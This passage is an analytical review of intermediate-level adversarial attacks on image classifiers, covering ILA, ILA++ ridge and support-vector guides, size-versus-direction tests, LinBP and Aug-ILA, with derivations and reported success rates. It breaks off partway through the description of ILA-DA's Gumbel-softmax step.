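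For a few images, Huang and colleagues plotted the plane through the clean image, the I-FGSM image and the refined image. The refined image seemed to lie in a direction closer to perpendicular to the boundary than the I-FGSM image did. This fits their account, though they present it only as a rough indication.

In their main experiment, which concerns the last layers, Huang and colleagues built two variants of ResNet18, each with three extra linear layers before the final one. Only one variant had activation functions after the extra layers. In that variant, ILA's transfer declined more slowly towards the end of the network, but ILA also did worse at earlier layers, as one would expect if nonlinear operations in the head make the approximation less accurate. They cautiously conclude that extreme linearity is associated with poor performance.

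The association seems real, but it has more than one possible cause. Several linear layers in a row without activations are equivalent to a single linear layer. Attacking any of them is much like attacking the last layer, so whatever makes the last layer a poor choice would make the others poor choices too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the cause is a mismatch between the source's boundary and the one shared by most networks.

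Nobody measured that shared boundary. Huang and colleagues define it as the majority vote of a large number of networks and expect it to be fairly linear at most layers, because averaging over many networks reduces variance. It is not obvious how to draw such a boundary in one network's activations, because the other networks classify images and can give different labels to two images with identical activations at layer l of ResNet18.

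The weak results at the last layers may have a simpler explanation. Only the loss follows the final linear layer, so ILA's fixed vector has little to replace there, and ILA should perform about as well as I-FGSM. It did in the 2018 sweep, where SENet18 kept 43.4% accuracy after ILA on layer 6 and 44.4% after I-FGSM.

This fits a suggestion by Guo and colleagues that their own version of the attack transfers well partly because it replaces a nonlinear head with a linear one, and more linear models tend to produce more transferable images. If the attack benefits from removing nonlinearity, the head must have some to remove, but the more nonlinear the head is, the less accurately a single direction can approximate it. A middle layer would be a compromise between these two effects, and the explanation would not require a consensus boundary. This too is a conjecture, and no one has tested it against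 the three-factor explanation.

### Shared features and aligned gradients

The 2018 version started from the hypothesis that networks share features up to some layer. To support this, it attacked each of the 256 channels in one layer of ResNet18 separately and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Channels whose activations varied more across the dataset gave better transfer. The paper's explanation is that such channels carry more information and are more likely to have counterparts in other networks. But a channel that varies a lot may also be easier to move a long way, so the experiment does not show whether the better transfer came from shared features or from larger changes in activation.

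Direct comparisons of networks make the idea less convincing. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that networks are most alike in their first layers and again towards the end, with lower and more variable similarity in between. If similarity alone determined the best layer to attack, the attacker should avoid the middle ones. Similarity could still be part of the explanation, because although the first layers are alike, a change made there has to pass through almost the whole network before it affects the label.

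Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, look at gradients instead. In their tests on pairs of VGG-19 networks, the two networks' input gradients became less alike as I-FGSM went on. They point out that ILA's guide is approximately a multiple of the loss gradient at the clean image's activations, which requires the two to be nearly parallel. If so, ILA would keep using a gradient from the start of the search, where networks agree more, instead of following the source's gradient as it diverges from those of other networks. Their analysis also assumes that the layers below l are similar across networks, so it explains why replacing the head helps better than it explains where the head should begin.

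### Layer sweeps on other networks

The tests of the three factors all used small CIFAR-10 networks, but the results on which layer is best also cover other datasets and networks. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) compared ILA with their own ILA++ at different layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ILA++ builds its guide from every step of the baseline attack rather than from the final image alone. They took the activations after each convolutional layer of VGG-19 and at the end of each block of ResNet-50. The budget was 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, or just under 8 out of 255.

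ILA++, with its better guide, beat ILA at almost every layer, but both worked best at the same layer. Li, Guo and Chen could therefore reuse the last-peak rule unchanged. In later experiments, Guo and colleagues used the first block of ResNet-50's third stage by default.

On the victims Li, Guo and Chen plotted, even the worst layer beat the baseline. That is more encouraging than the 2018 sweeps, where a poor layer often did harm, but the comparison was also easier. The baseline was plain I-FGSM, which fooled a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 only 48.27% of the time, while ILA at its chosen layer reached 82.73%. With a gap of 34 points, a layer can be far from the best and still beat the baseline. A stronger baseline such as MI-FGSM leaves less room for a bad choice. The refinement stage also ran for 100 steps instead of 10. And for VGG-19, they describe results for only the first 13 layers, though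 the network has 16 convolutional layers, so their comparison may not cover the very late layers, where ILA gained least on CIFAR-10.

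## Guides built by regression from every step of the baseline attack

ILA takes its guide from x′ alone, although ten steps of I-FGSM also produce nine intermediate images. The attacker can compute the loss of each image, so the baseline attack yields a small dataset relating changes at layer l to the loss. ILA++, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, fits a linear regression to these data and uses the coefficients as the guide, leaving the rest of the refinement stage unchanged. Guo and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of regression in 2022.

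### Predicting the loss from the feature perturbation

Let x₀ be the clean image and x₁, …, x_p the images after each baseline step, so that x_p = x′. For each image the attacker records two things, the feature perturbation dₜ = F_l(xₜ) − F_l(x) and the loss rₜ = J(xₜ, y). The regression predicts the loss as the dot product w · dₜ, where w has one coefficient for each of the m activations in the layer. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the feature perturbations, and r the list of losses. Li and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses the w that minimizes

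‖r − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term sums the squared prediction errors. The second penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some penalty is needed because there are about ten data points and a huge number of coefficients, so infinitely many choices of w would fit the losses perfectly.

The refinement stage then maximizes w · (F_l(x″) − F_l(x)), the loss the regression predicts for the final image. In effect, the attacker replaces the source model's head with a linear function fitted to the steps of the baseline attack.

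The clean image also supplies a row of H, but its feature perturbation is zero, so the model predicts a loss of zero for it whatever w is. That row doesn't affect the guide, so ten baseline steps give ten useful rows.

### Inverting a small matrix instead of a large one

At the minimum, the gradient of the ridge objective with respect to w is zero, which gives

(HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀr

Solving this directly requires inverting an m × m matrix. At the layer of ResNet-50 that Guo and colleagues use by default, the activations form 1,024 channels of 14 × 14 values, so m = 200,704. The matrix would have about 40 billion entries and take up about 160 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The attacker would need a new one for every image.

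There is a way around this. Rearranging the equation gives λw = Hᵀ(r − Hw), so w is Hᵀ times some short vector a, with one entry per row of H. In other words, the guide is always a weighted sum of the baseline's feature perturbations, and the attacker only has to find the weights. Since a = (r − Hw)/λ, substituting w = Hᵀa gives

λa = r − HHᵀa, and therefore a = (HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹r

The guide is then

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹r

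The matrix HHᵀ holds the dot products between pairs of feature perturbations. With ten baseline steps, it is 11 × 11, or 10 × 10 without the row of zeros. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) derives the same formula and calls it the simplest form of the kernel trick. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on tree ensembles, proves that the large and small versions of the formula agree by multiplying out both sides.

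Li and colleagues reach the small matrix by another route, the Woodbury identity, but their printed version of it leaves out an inverse. It equates HᵀH + λI with

(1/λ)I − (1/λ)Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹H

That expression is actually the inverse of HᵀH + λI. When H is zero, the printed equation becomes λI = (1/λ)I, which is false unless λ = 1. The appendix of the 2022 extension repeats the error, but it is only typographical, because the objective that Li and colleagues then optimize is the one the correct identity gives, apart from a factor of 1/λ that does not affect the search.

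Their form computes the guide as the difference between two vectors that are nearly equal when λ is small, so rounding errors can spoil the result. The shorter formula avoids this problem.

If H has a single row d_p, the formula gives a positive multiple of d_p for any λ. The guide's length does not affect the sign steps, so the attack is exactly ILA. In experiments, Li and colleagues got identical results from the two methods when the baseline took only one step.

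### What the penalty does to the guide

When λ is very large, HHᵀ is negligible next to λI, and (HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹ is close to (1/λ)I. The coefficients themselves shrink towards zero, but their direction settles on

Hᵀr = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + r_p d_p

which is the sum of the feature perturbations, each weighted by its loss. This limit needs no inverse at all.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the baseline attack runs for two steps. After the first step, the feature perturbation is (1, 0) and the loss is 1. After the second, the perturbation is (1, 1) and the loss is 3. The table shows the guide under ILA and under ridge regression with different penalties.

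| Method | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (1, 1) | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILA | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Ridge, λ close to 0 | −1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Ridge, very large λ | 1 | 3 | (4, 3), up to scale |

The first step changed only the first activation and ended at a loss of 1. The second step changed only the second activation and added 2 to the loss, so that activation gets twice the coefficient. With almost no penalty, the regression gives coefficients of (1, 2), which fit both losses exactly, predicting 1 for the first step and 1 + 2 = 3 for the second.

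With a very large penalty, the first activation gets the larger coefficient instead, because it appears in both feature perturbations, even though it did less to raise the loss. The guide (4, 3) predicts the losses poorly. It gives 4 and 7 for losses of 1 and 3, and rescaling would not fix the ratio. At λ = 1 the two tendencies happen to cancel, and ridge regression returns ILA's own guide.

In general, Hastie's analysis splits the rows of H into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s that measures how far the baseline moved along it. Ridge regression multiplies each direction's contribution by s/(s² + λ). This factor is about 1/s when λ is tiny, which gives the largest boost to directions in which the baseline hardly moved, and proportional to s when λ is huge, so the directions in which it moved most dominate.

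Li and colleagues observe that the later images of an I-FGSM run are highly correlated, which is a plausible reason to avoid a small λ here. With almost no penalty, the regression has to fit the differences in loss between these images using small differences in their activations, so it will assign large coefficients to changes that may be irrelevant outside that run.

Li and colleagues tested different values of λ on CIFAR-100, with VGG-19 as the source and four victims. Small values lowered success rates on both the source and the victims. The average success rate on the victims was highest at λ = 10, at 79.55%, and was 79.38% in the limit of infinite λ. They used the limit in their remaining experiments, partly to save computation. Inverting an 11 × 11 matrix takes little computation anyway, so the more useful benefit is probably that the attacker doesn't have to tune λ.

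ILA++ takes about as long as ILA because both methods spend most of their running time on backpropagation in the refinement stage. For 100 images and 100 refinement steps on VGG-19, ILA took 70.1 seconds on a CPU and ILA++ took 71.7. On a GPU, both took 2.34 seconds.

### The lead over ILA

Both papers tested the methods on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source model and the same ten victim architectures. Each used 5,000 images that the victims classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the average success rates on the victims, in percent, when the guides come from ten I-FGSM steps. The results for budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 are from the 2020 paper, and the others are from the 2022 extension.

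| Budget | I-FGSM | ILA | ILA++ | Lead over ILA, points | Share of ILA's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.70 | 27.32 | 30.59 | 3.27 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 (7.65/255) | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 | 3.97 | 9.1% |
| 8/255 | 27.46 | 60.02 | 63.38 | 3.36 | 8.4% |
| 0.05 (12.75/255) | 41.06 | 79.68 | 81.59 | 1.91 | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | 48.35 | 87.45 | 88.57 | 1.12 | 8.9% |
| 0.1 (25.5/255) | 55.34 | 94.89 | 95.08 | 0.19 | 3.7% |

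ILA++ does better than ILA at every budget, but most of its improvement over I-FGSM comes from having a refinement stage at all. At 8/255, ILA++ improves on I-FGSM by 35.92 points, and ILA, which uses a single guide, improves on it by 32.56, about nine tenths as much.

ILA++'s lead over ILA is small but probably not noise. At a budget of 0.03, ILA++ beat ILA on all ten victims, by 2.9 (VGG-19) to 4.9 points (PNASNet). With an ℓ2 limit instead, Li and colleagues found an average lead of 2.05 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

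As the budget grows, ILA++'s lead in percentage points shrinks, partly because ILA leaves fewer failures to fix. The last column accounts for this by giving the percentage of ILA's failures that ILA++ removes. That figure stays at 8 to 9% for budgets from 0.03 to 16/255 but falls below 4% at 0.1, so having fewer failures to fix doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. However, 0.1 is well above 16/255, which most of this literature treats as the upper end.

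The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-100. ILA++ led ILA by 1.89 points at 0.03, 0.36 at 0.05 and 0.28 at 0.1, or 8%, 4% and 9% of ILA's failures.

### Ridge, ElasticNet and support vector regression

If the attack works because a linear model predicts the loss, a different linear model might predict it better. Guo and colleagues compared ridge regression with two alternatives, using the same I-FGSM steps and refinement stage. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average success rate on victim models was 63.38% for ridge regression, 64.01% for support vector regression and 50.07% for ElasticNet.

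ElasticNet adds a second penalty to the ridge objective, λ₁ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed the method for data with many more variables than observations, such as measurements of thousands of genes in fewer than 100 patients. The attack's regression is an extreme case, with ten baseline steps as observations and 200,704 activations as variables. Unlike a geneticist looking for the few genes that matter, however, the attacker does not need to narrow down the variables.

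A zero coefficient removes an activation from the objective, so the search no longer pushes it in either direction. Guo and colleagues argue that a sparse guide weakens the attack, even on the source model, by restricting the directions in which it can change the features, and their results support this. The table shows how attack success changed with λ₁ at a budget of 8/255.

| λ₁ | Average success on victims | Success on source |
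|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.07% | 99.92% |
| 0.1 | 46.45% | 99.90% |
| 0.5 | 36.40% | 99.36% |
| 1.0 | 31.97% | 98.16% |

At λ₁ = 1.0, refinement loses most of its benefit over I-FGSM alone, which reaches 27.46%. Results on the source model change much less, which makes sense if a few activations are enough to change the source's label but have no exact counterparts in other networks.

Zou and Hastie's work suggests two more reasons why sparsity hurts. With the absolute-value penalty alone, a regression can keep no more variables than it has observations, which here means about ten activations. It also tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group and drop the rest, more or less arbitrarily. This would happen often, because large groups of activations will rise and fall together over ten similar images. The ridge part of ElasticNet counteracts both problems, but only if it is strong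 enough.

With a huge ridge penalty, ElasticNet moves each entry of Hᵀr towards zero by λ₁/2, stopping at zero. In the two-activation example, where Hᵀr is (4, 3), setting λ₁ = 6 gives (1, 0). The second activation would then have no effect on the search, even though changing it had tripled the loss.

The example also shows a difference from ridge regression, whose guide is always a combination of feature perturbations that real images produced. Setting individual entries of the guide to zero generally gives a direction that is no longer such a combination, and changes to the pixels may not be able to move the features closely along it.

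However, sparsity may not explain the whole gap between ElasticNet and ridge regression. With the ridge penalty used for the ridge result, λ = 10¹⁰, setting λ₁ = 0.05 would have shrunk each entry of Hᵀr by only 0.025, and ElasticNet should have done nearly as well as ridge. It trailed by 13 points, so its ridge penalty was probably much weaker, which can itself reduce transfer. The steady decline as λ₁ rises is better evidence against sparsity than the comparison between the two methods.

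### How much the regression contributes

Support vector regression did best, but how it did so raises a doubt about the role of the regression. It ignores prediction errors up to a fixed size and penalizes larger ones by the excess times a constant C. *A tutorial on support vector regression* (Smola and Schölkopf, 2004) shows that the resulting w is a weighted sum of the data rows, with no weight larger than C in absolute value. Any row whose error exceeds the tolerance gets a weight of exactly C or −C.

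Guo and colleagues set C to 10⁻¹⁰ and left out the intercept, the constant term that a regression normally adds to its predictions. Weights that small make every prediction almost zero, so the regression underpredicts the loss of each baseline image above the tolerance and gives that image the maximum weight, C. The losses have no further effect on the guide, which becomes C times the plain sum d₁ + d₂ + … + d_p.

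Ridge regression was also close to its large-λ limit. Guo and colleagues report an average feature perturbation of about 1,900 for I-FGSM. If all ten rows of H were that long, the eigenvalues of HHᵀ would sum to about 37 million, and λ = 10¹⁰ is about 270 times that. The ridge guide was therefore practically the loss-weighted sum Hᵀr, and comparing the two regressions amounted to comparing loss weights with equal weights. Equal weights did slightly better, by 1.00 point at 4/255, 0.63 at 8/255 and 0.08 at 16/255, and also did better at all three ℓ2 budgets. With a stronger baseline attack the order reversed, so the choice of weights probably matters little.

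The test of λ on CIFAR-100 supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues scaled each feature perturbation to length 1 before fitting the regression. With ten rows of length 1, the eigenvalues of HHᵀ add up to ten, so even λ = 10 is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. The results of 79.55% and 79.38% therefore both come from heavily penalized regressions, and they differ by about five images out of 3,000. The poor results at small λ are more informative, because the regression fits the recorded losses most closely there and still did not produce a better guide.

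What remains is the benefit of adding up the steps. Write cₜ for the change in activations that step t alone caused, F_l(xₜ) − F_l(xₜ₋₁). Each feature perturbation dₜ is the sum of the changes up to that step. In these terms, the guides are

- ILA: c₁ + c₂ + … + c_p
- equal weights: p·c₁ + (p − 1)·c₂ + … + c_p
- loss weights: (r₁ + … + r_p)·c₁ + (r₂ + … + r_p)·c₂ + … + r_p·c_p

ILA counts each step's change once. Loss weighting and equal weighting count early changes more heavily, because those changes are still present in all the later feature perturbations. The loss normally rises during the attack, and when it does, loss weighting favors early changes less than equal weighting does. In the example, the two steps caused changes of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which loss weighting counts in the ratio 4 to 3 and equal weighting in the ratio 2 to 1.

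The average success rates at 8/255 follow the same order, with 60.02% for ILA, 63.38% with loss weights and 64.01% with equal weights. This suggests that ILA++ improves on ILA mainly by favouring the baseline's early steps. That would fit a separate observation by Li and colleagues that earlier I-FGSM images make better guides than later ones, which they attribute to less overfitting to the source model. The evidence is indirect, because neither paper tests guides with hand-picked weights on the steps. An easy check would be to test a guide whose weights decline from the first step to the last and are set without regression.

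Scaling the rows has a similar effect. Feature perturbations tend to grow during the attack, so dividing each one by its length shifts weight towards the early steps. Li and colleagues introduced the scaling because the lengths on CIFAR-100 ranged from almost 0 to more than 100, and the longest perturbations dominated the sum. Scaling raised the success rate of images made on a wide ResNet against VGG-19 from 85.27% to 85.53%, about eight more images out of 3,000.

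## Size and direction: what makes the refined perturbation transfer

The refinement stage maximizes the dot product between the feature perturbation and the guide, which increases with both the perturbation's size and its alignment with the guide. A refined image may transfer better than the baseline because it changes the activations more, because it changes them in a better direction, or both. Guo and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their 2022 paper. They used the same ResNet-50 source, ten ImageNet victims and ten-step I-FGSM baseline as in their comparison of regression methods, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

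### Larger perturbations, higher success

In a comparison of I-FGSM alone with refinement guided by ridge regression, ElasticNet and support vector regression, the attacks with longer feature perturbations also had higher average success on the victim models. Within a single method, size and success also rose together as the penalty in ridge regression or the constant C in support vector regression varied, although both settings mattered only within a limited range.

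Two other comparisons also link larger feature perturbations to better transfer. In 2020 Li and colleagues found that ILA++ changed ResNet-50's activations more than ILA did and transferred better. It raised the source model's loss slightly less, so the better transfer didn't come from a stronger attack on the source. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, found that as I-FGSM took more steps on Inception-v3, its feature perturbations shrank and its success on Inception-v4 fell. MI-FGSM, which transfers better, kept its feature perturbations large.

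These are all correlations. Changing the regression, the penalty or the number of steps changes both the size and the direction of the feature perturbation, and a better guide could both improve transfer and allow a larger perturbation. Guo and colleagues argue that direction must matter too, because support vector regression had a higher success rate than ridge regression, and ridge did not produce larger perturbations. But size alone could also explain that result, since support vector regression did not produce the smaller perturbations.

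### Rewarding direction alone

To remove the reward for size, they divided the feature perturbation by its length. With Δ for the feature perturbation and w for the guide, the search then maximizes

(Δ / ‖Δ‖) · w

For a fixed guide, this depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The gradient with respect to Δ shows how the search changes. For the ordinary dot product it is w, but for the direction-only objective it is

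(w − (w · u)u) / ‖Δ‖, where u = Δ / ‖Δ‖

The direction-only objective pushes along the part of the guide w that is perpendicular to the current feature perturbation Δ, so small steps turn the perturbation without lengthening it. Suppose w = (3, 4) and Δ = (4, 3). The ordinary objective pushes both activations up, in the ratio 3 to 4. The direction-only objective pushes along (−0.84, 1.12), which lowers the first activation and raises the second.

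The table gives success rates in percent for this attack and for the random guides described below. The first three columns are averages over the ten victims, and all the guides use ridge regression.

| Attack | Victims, 4/255 | Victims, 8/255 | Victims, 16/255 | Source, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM alone | 11.70 | 27.46 | 48.35 | 100.00 |
| Ordinary objective | 30.59 | 63.38 | 88.57 | 99.96 |
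| Direction only | 14.38 | 25.66 | 31.48 | 99.94 |
| Guide from image noise | 6.75 | 21.25 | 51.14 | 90.94 |
| Guide from feature noise | 4.15 | 12.26 | 34.97 | 68.44 |

At 8/255, rewarding only direction lowered the average success rate on other classifiers from 63.38% to 25.66%, slightly below I-FGSM without refinement. The images still fooled the source model almost every time, so the loss was in transfer.

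The direction-only figures here come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives 11.39%, 22.63% and 29.17% instead, with no explanation for the difference. The table is probably the better source, because its averages match its results for the individual victims. The choice matters most at 4/255, where the text's figure is just below the baseline's 11.70% and the table's is above it.

At that small budget, the direction-only attack beat I-FGSM on all ten victim models. Support vector regression gave a similar average, 14.68%. Direction-only ridge also beat I-FGSM with an ℓ2 limit of 5, by 30.21% to 26.16%. So a good direction can improve transfer even without a reward for size, but the improvement is small. At 4/255 it was 2.68 points, compared with 18.89 for the ordinary objective. With larger budgets the direction-only attack fell behind the baseline, which makes sense if its objective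 does little to reward larger perturbations.

In this test, Guo and colleagues also scaled the baseline's feature perturbations to length 1 before fitting the guide by regression. This scaling is unlikely to have caused the drop, because when Li and colleagues used it in 2020 with the ordinary objective, the success rate rose slightly.

The new objective may have done more than remove the reward for size, though. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the feature perturbation lines up with the guide, but sign steps stay the same size, so later steps could follow minor details of the source model. Dividing by the length also makes the objective nonlinear in the activations, which could itself reduce transfer if the attack works partly because the head is linear. A cleaner test would keep the angle fixed and vary only the length.

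Li and colleagues did something close to this in 2023 by editing the activations directly, and found that larger changes in a fixed direction raised the loss of both the source and victim models. This is better evidence that size has an effect of its own, but the victim in that test shared the source's lower layers, and not every edited set of activations corresponds to an image within the perturbation budget.

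### Large perturbations in random directions

In the opposite test, Guo and colleagues kept the reward for size and replaced the guide with one based on random noise. In one version, they made several copies of the clean image with Gaussian noise added, recorded the activations and loss for each, and fitted the regression to these data. In the other, they added the noise directly to the activations at layer l. They left the refinement stage unchanged.

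A large feature perturbation is not enough for good transfer. The average length of the feature perturbations from the random guides reached 2,077.92, about 8% more than the 1,921.30 of I-FGSM. Yet their best average success rate on the victims was 21.25%, compared with 27.46% for I-FGSM. Noise in the activations gave an even lower rate, 12.26% for ridge regression.

The main reason is probably the number of dimensions. The layer has 200,704 activations, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/448 with any given direction, such as the one that raises the loss fastest. Even the best combination of ten random directions would typically reach only about 0.007. The regression can only combine the directions it receives, so random ones give it almost no useful information. I-FGSM, by contrast, follows the loss gradient for ten steps and supplies directions that are known to fool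 the source.

Noise added to the image gives a somewhat better guide than a random vector at the hidden layer, which may not correspond to any image. The noise passes through the lower layers, so it changes the activations in ways that an image can produce. Different noisy copies may also change the activations in partly the same way, and combining them would reinforce the shared changes.

The success rates on the source model, ResNet-50, support this explanation. The ordinary ridge guide fooled it 99.96% of the time, compared with 90.94% for the image-noise guide and 68.44% for the feature-noise guide. An attack that often fails on its own source model is unlikely to transfer well. Still, 68.44% is high for an essentially arbitrary guide, so moving the activations a long way in almost any direction does some damage.

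That damage grows quickly with the budget. At 16/255, the image-noise guide reached 51.14% success on the victims, beating I-FGSM's 48.35%. Random guides transfer poorly, as Guo and colleagues say, compared with the ordinary ridge guide (88.57%), but not compared with I-FGSM at this budget. From 4/255 to 16/255, success rose more than sevenfold with the image-noise guide and about fourfold with I-FGSM, but only about twofold with the direction-only attack. Direction seems to matter most when the budget is small, while a larger budget lets size partly make up for a poor direction.

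### A size-only attack that transfers

Naseer and colleagues' 2018 attack does well without any guide. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image and increases the distance between its activations and those of the clean image. The noise is necessary because, at the clean image, the distance is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The attack uses neither labels nor the classification loss.

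*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of this attack. With VGG-16 as the source and a budget of 16 out of 255, it reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 69.2% under I-FGSM and 20.4% under MI-FGSM. It also beat both on Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

This is consistent with the random-guide results, because an attack that rewards only size still favours some directions over others. Let r be a small change to the pixels and D the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. The change in activations is about Dr, and the gradient of half its squared length is DᵀDr. Repeated steps along this gradient favour the pixel patterns to which the layer responds most strongly, much as the power method finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The real attack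 uses sign steps and clipping, so this is only an approximation. A random guide, however, ties the search to a direction that may be hard to reach and may have little bearing on how any network classifies images.

If different networks respond strongly to similar patterns, the size-only attack can find a direction that transfers, even though it doesn't optimize for one. This seems to depend heavily on the source model. Naseer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Inception and ResNet models did not allow enough feature distortion for this kind of attack. In the 2020 paper, VGG-16 gave better transfer than AlexNet or SqueezeNet, and its best layer was the third convolution in the third block.

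The tests on ResNet-50 suggest that, at that layer and a budget of 8/255, the attack needs both a useful direction and a reward for size to improve much on I-FGSM. On a VGG network, though, maximizing size may be enough to find a useful direction. No experiment here shows how much of the difference between two successful guides, such as those of ILA and ILA++, comes from size and how much from direction.

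### Replacing the head with a linear function

Besides the perturbation's size and direction, ILA may transfer better because it replaces the source model's head with a linear function. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, describe ILA as replacing the upper layers with an identity map, which returns its input unchanged, and the softmax and cross-entropy with a linear loss. They suggest that the greater linearity may explain part of ILA's success but leave the question to future work.

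Their own experiments show that more linear upper layers can improve transfer. On CIFAR-10, they removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19. A ReLU sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so removing these ReLUs makes the upper part of the network linear up to the softmax. The table shows success rates on one of their victims, a wide ResNet, at a budget of 0.03.

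| Gradient used for the attack | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.52% | 64.32% |
| ReLUs removed, no retraining | 28.70% | 76.70% |
| ReLUs removed, best retraining length | 55.38% | 91.36% |
| Original network, ReLUs ignored in the backward pass | 55.64% | 91.60% |

Removing the ReLUs helped I-FGSM immediately, even though it made the network a worse classifier, but it hurt FGSM until the network was retrained. The proposed explanation is that a source model with poor predictions has gradients unlike those of the victims, so linearity has to be weighed against accuracy. The retraining result is somewhat optimistic because it uses the number of epochs that gave the best transfer.

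The last row is LinBP, the paper's own method. It computes the predictions and the loss with the original network but leaves out the upper ReLUs when computing the gradient. This worked about as well as the best retrained network, so a linear backward pass is enough to get most of the benefit. ILA also changes only the gradient above layer l, and it reached 87.66% in the same setting.

The similar results make the linear-head explanation plausible, but they don't show that ILA works for the same reason. LinBP keeps the trained weights of the upper layers and updates the loss at every step, while ILA discards both once it has the guide. Linearity is also not sufficient, because a random guide gives a perfectly linear head too and transfers poorly at 8/255, so the linear function has to retain something of what the original head computes.

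### The guide as an approximate gradient

In 2023 Li and colleagues proposed an answer to what ILA's guide retains. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's activations at the clean image. If the loss is roughly linear near that point, the increase caused by the baseline attack is

J(x′, y) − J(x, y) ≈ q · v

If v also points in the same direction as q, then

v ≈ [‖v‖² / (J(x′, y) − J(x, y))] · q

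The printed formula has ‖v‖ in place of ‖v‖², but this doesn't change the attack because the gradient's scale has no effect on sign steps.

On this reading, ILA follows a gradient close to Dᵀq. It recomputes D at every step but keeps the head's contribution fixed at its value for the clean image.

But the first equation does not imply the second, because it fixes only the dot product of q and v, and many vectors v have the same dot product with q. To see how close the two directions might be, suppose the baseline takes one small step along the plain gradient, without the sign operation. The pixels change by a multiple of Dᵀq, and the activations by a multiple of DDᵀq. The guide is therefore the loss gradient multiplied by DDᵀ, which strengthens the components that pixel changes affect strongly and weakens the others.

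ILA's pixel gradient is then proportional to DᵀDDᵀq, which is the I-FGSM gradient Dᵀq multiplied by DᵀD, the same matrix that appears in the size-only attack. Even in this simple case, the guide is weighted towards both directions that raise the loss and directions in which the feature perturbation can grow. Size and direction are therefore partly linked before refinement begins, which is another reason why comparing guides can't easily separate them.

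The approximation gets worse as the activations move away from those of the clean image. In a head with ReLUs, the gradient changes whenever a unit switches on or off. It also changes with the probabilities that the softmax produces. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the network's outputs is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

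Suppose a classifier with three classes predicts (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) for a clean image, where the first class is correct. The gradient is (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04). If a successful attack changes the predictions to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the gradient becomes (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05), which is more than ten times as long and points about 21 degrees away from the original, even if no ReLU has switched. It is hard to predict from the gradient at the clean image that the loss will soon rise so steeply, or that the second class will take almost all the probability.

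A guide from many steps is also less like a single gradient, because each baseline step uses the gradient at a new point and v combines their effects. The average slope along this path can differ a lot from the slope at the start. ILA++ also uses the earlier images, which lie closer to the clean one, but it weights each image's feature perturbation by its loss, so the later images usually count for more.

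In 2020, Li and colleagues varied the number of baseline steps, using VGG-19 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and found that ILA's success peaked at around ten steps and then declined. The decline fits the overfitting explanation. If only the clean gradient mattered, a single small step would give the best guide, so the rise before the peak suggests that the next few gradients add something useful that the first one lacks. The first-order reading is therefore more useful for explaining why the head should stay fixed than for choosing the best guide.

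## Changing the second search: augmented images, updated guides and averaged results

ILA++ computes a better guide before refinement begins and then keeps it fixed. *ILA-DA* (Yan, Cheung and Yeung, 2023) keeps ILA's projection but recomputes the guide at every step of the search, using images that it has transformed, reversed or blended. Yan's master's thesis, *Aug-ILA* (2022), had already combined earlier forms of these three operations.

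### Transforming the images

Random resizing helps ordinary attacks to transfer, and Yan carried the idea over to the refinement stage. Aug-ILA applies a random transformation T, such as a crop followed by resizing, to all the images that ILA uses. The search then increases

[F_l(T(x′)) − F_l(T(x))] · [F_l(T(x″)) − F_l(T(x))]

The three images need the same T at any given step. If x and x′ were cropped differently, the difference between their activations would mostly reflect the shift of the picture, which is far larger than the adversarial change. A guide computed from the uncropped images would not fit either, because cropping moves every object to a different place in the layer's grid of activations. The guide therefore has to be recomputed for each new T, so each step takes somewhat more computation. ILA runs x and x′ through the lower layers only once, whereas here they pass through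 at every step, although only x″ needs a backward pass.

Aug-ILA relies on standard transformations, whereas ILA-DA has a set of them, gives each a probability and learns the probabilities. Learning them by gradient is awkward because a random pick is all or nothing. A tiny change in a probability usually leaves the pick as it was and occasionally switches it completely, so the result has no useful slope. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the pick with a smooth approximation. For each transformation i, with probability pᵢ, it draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

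gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

sᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

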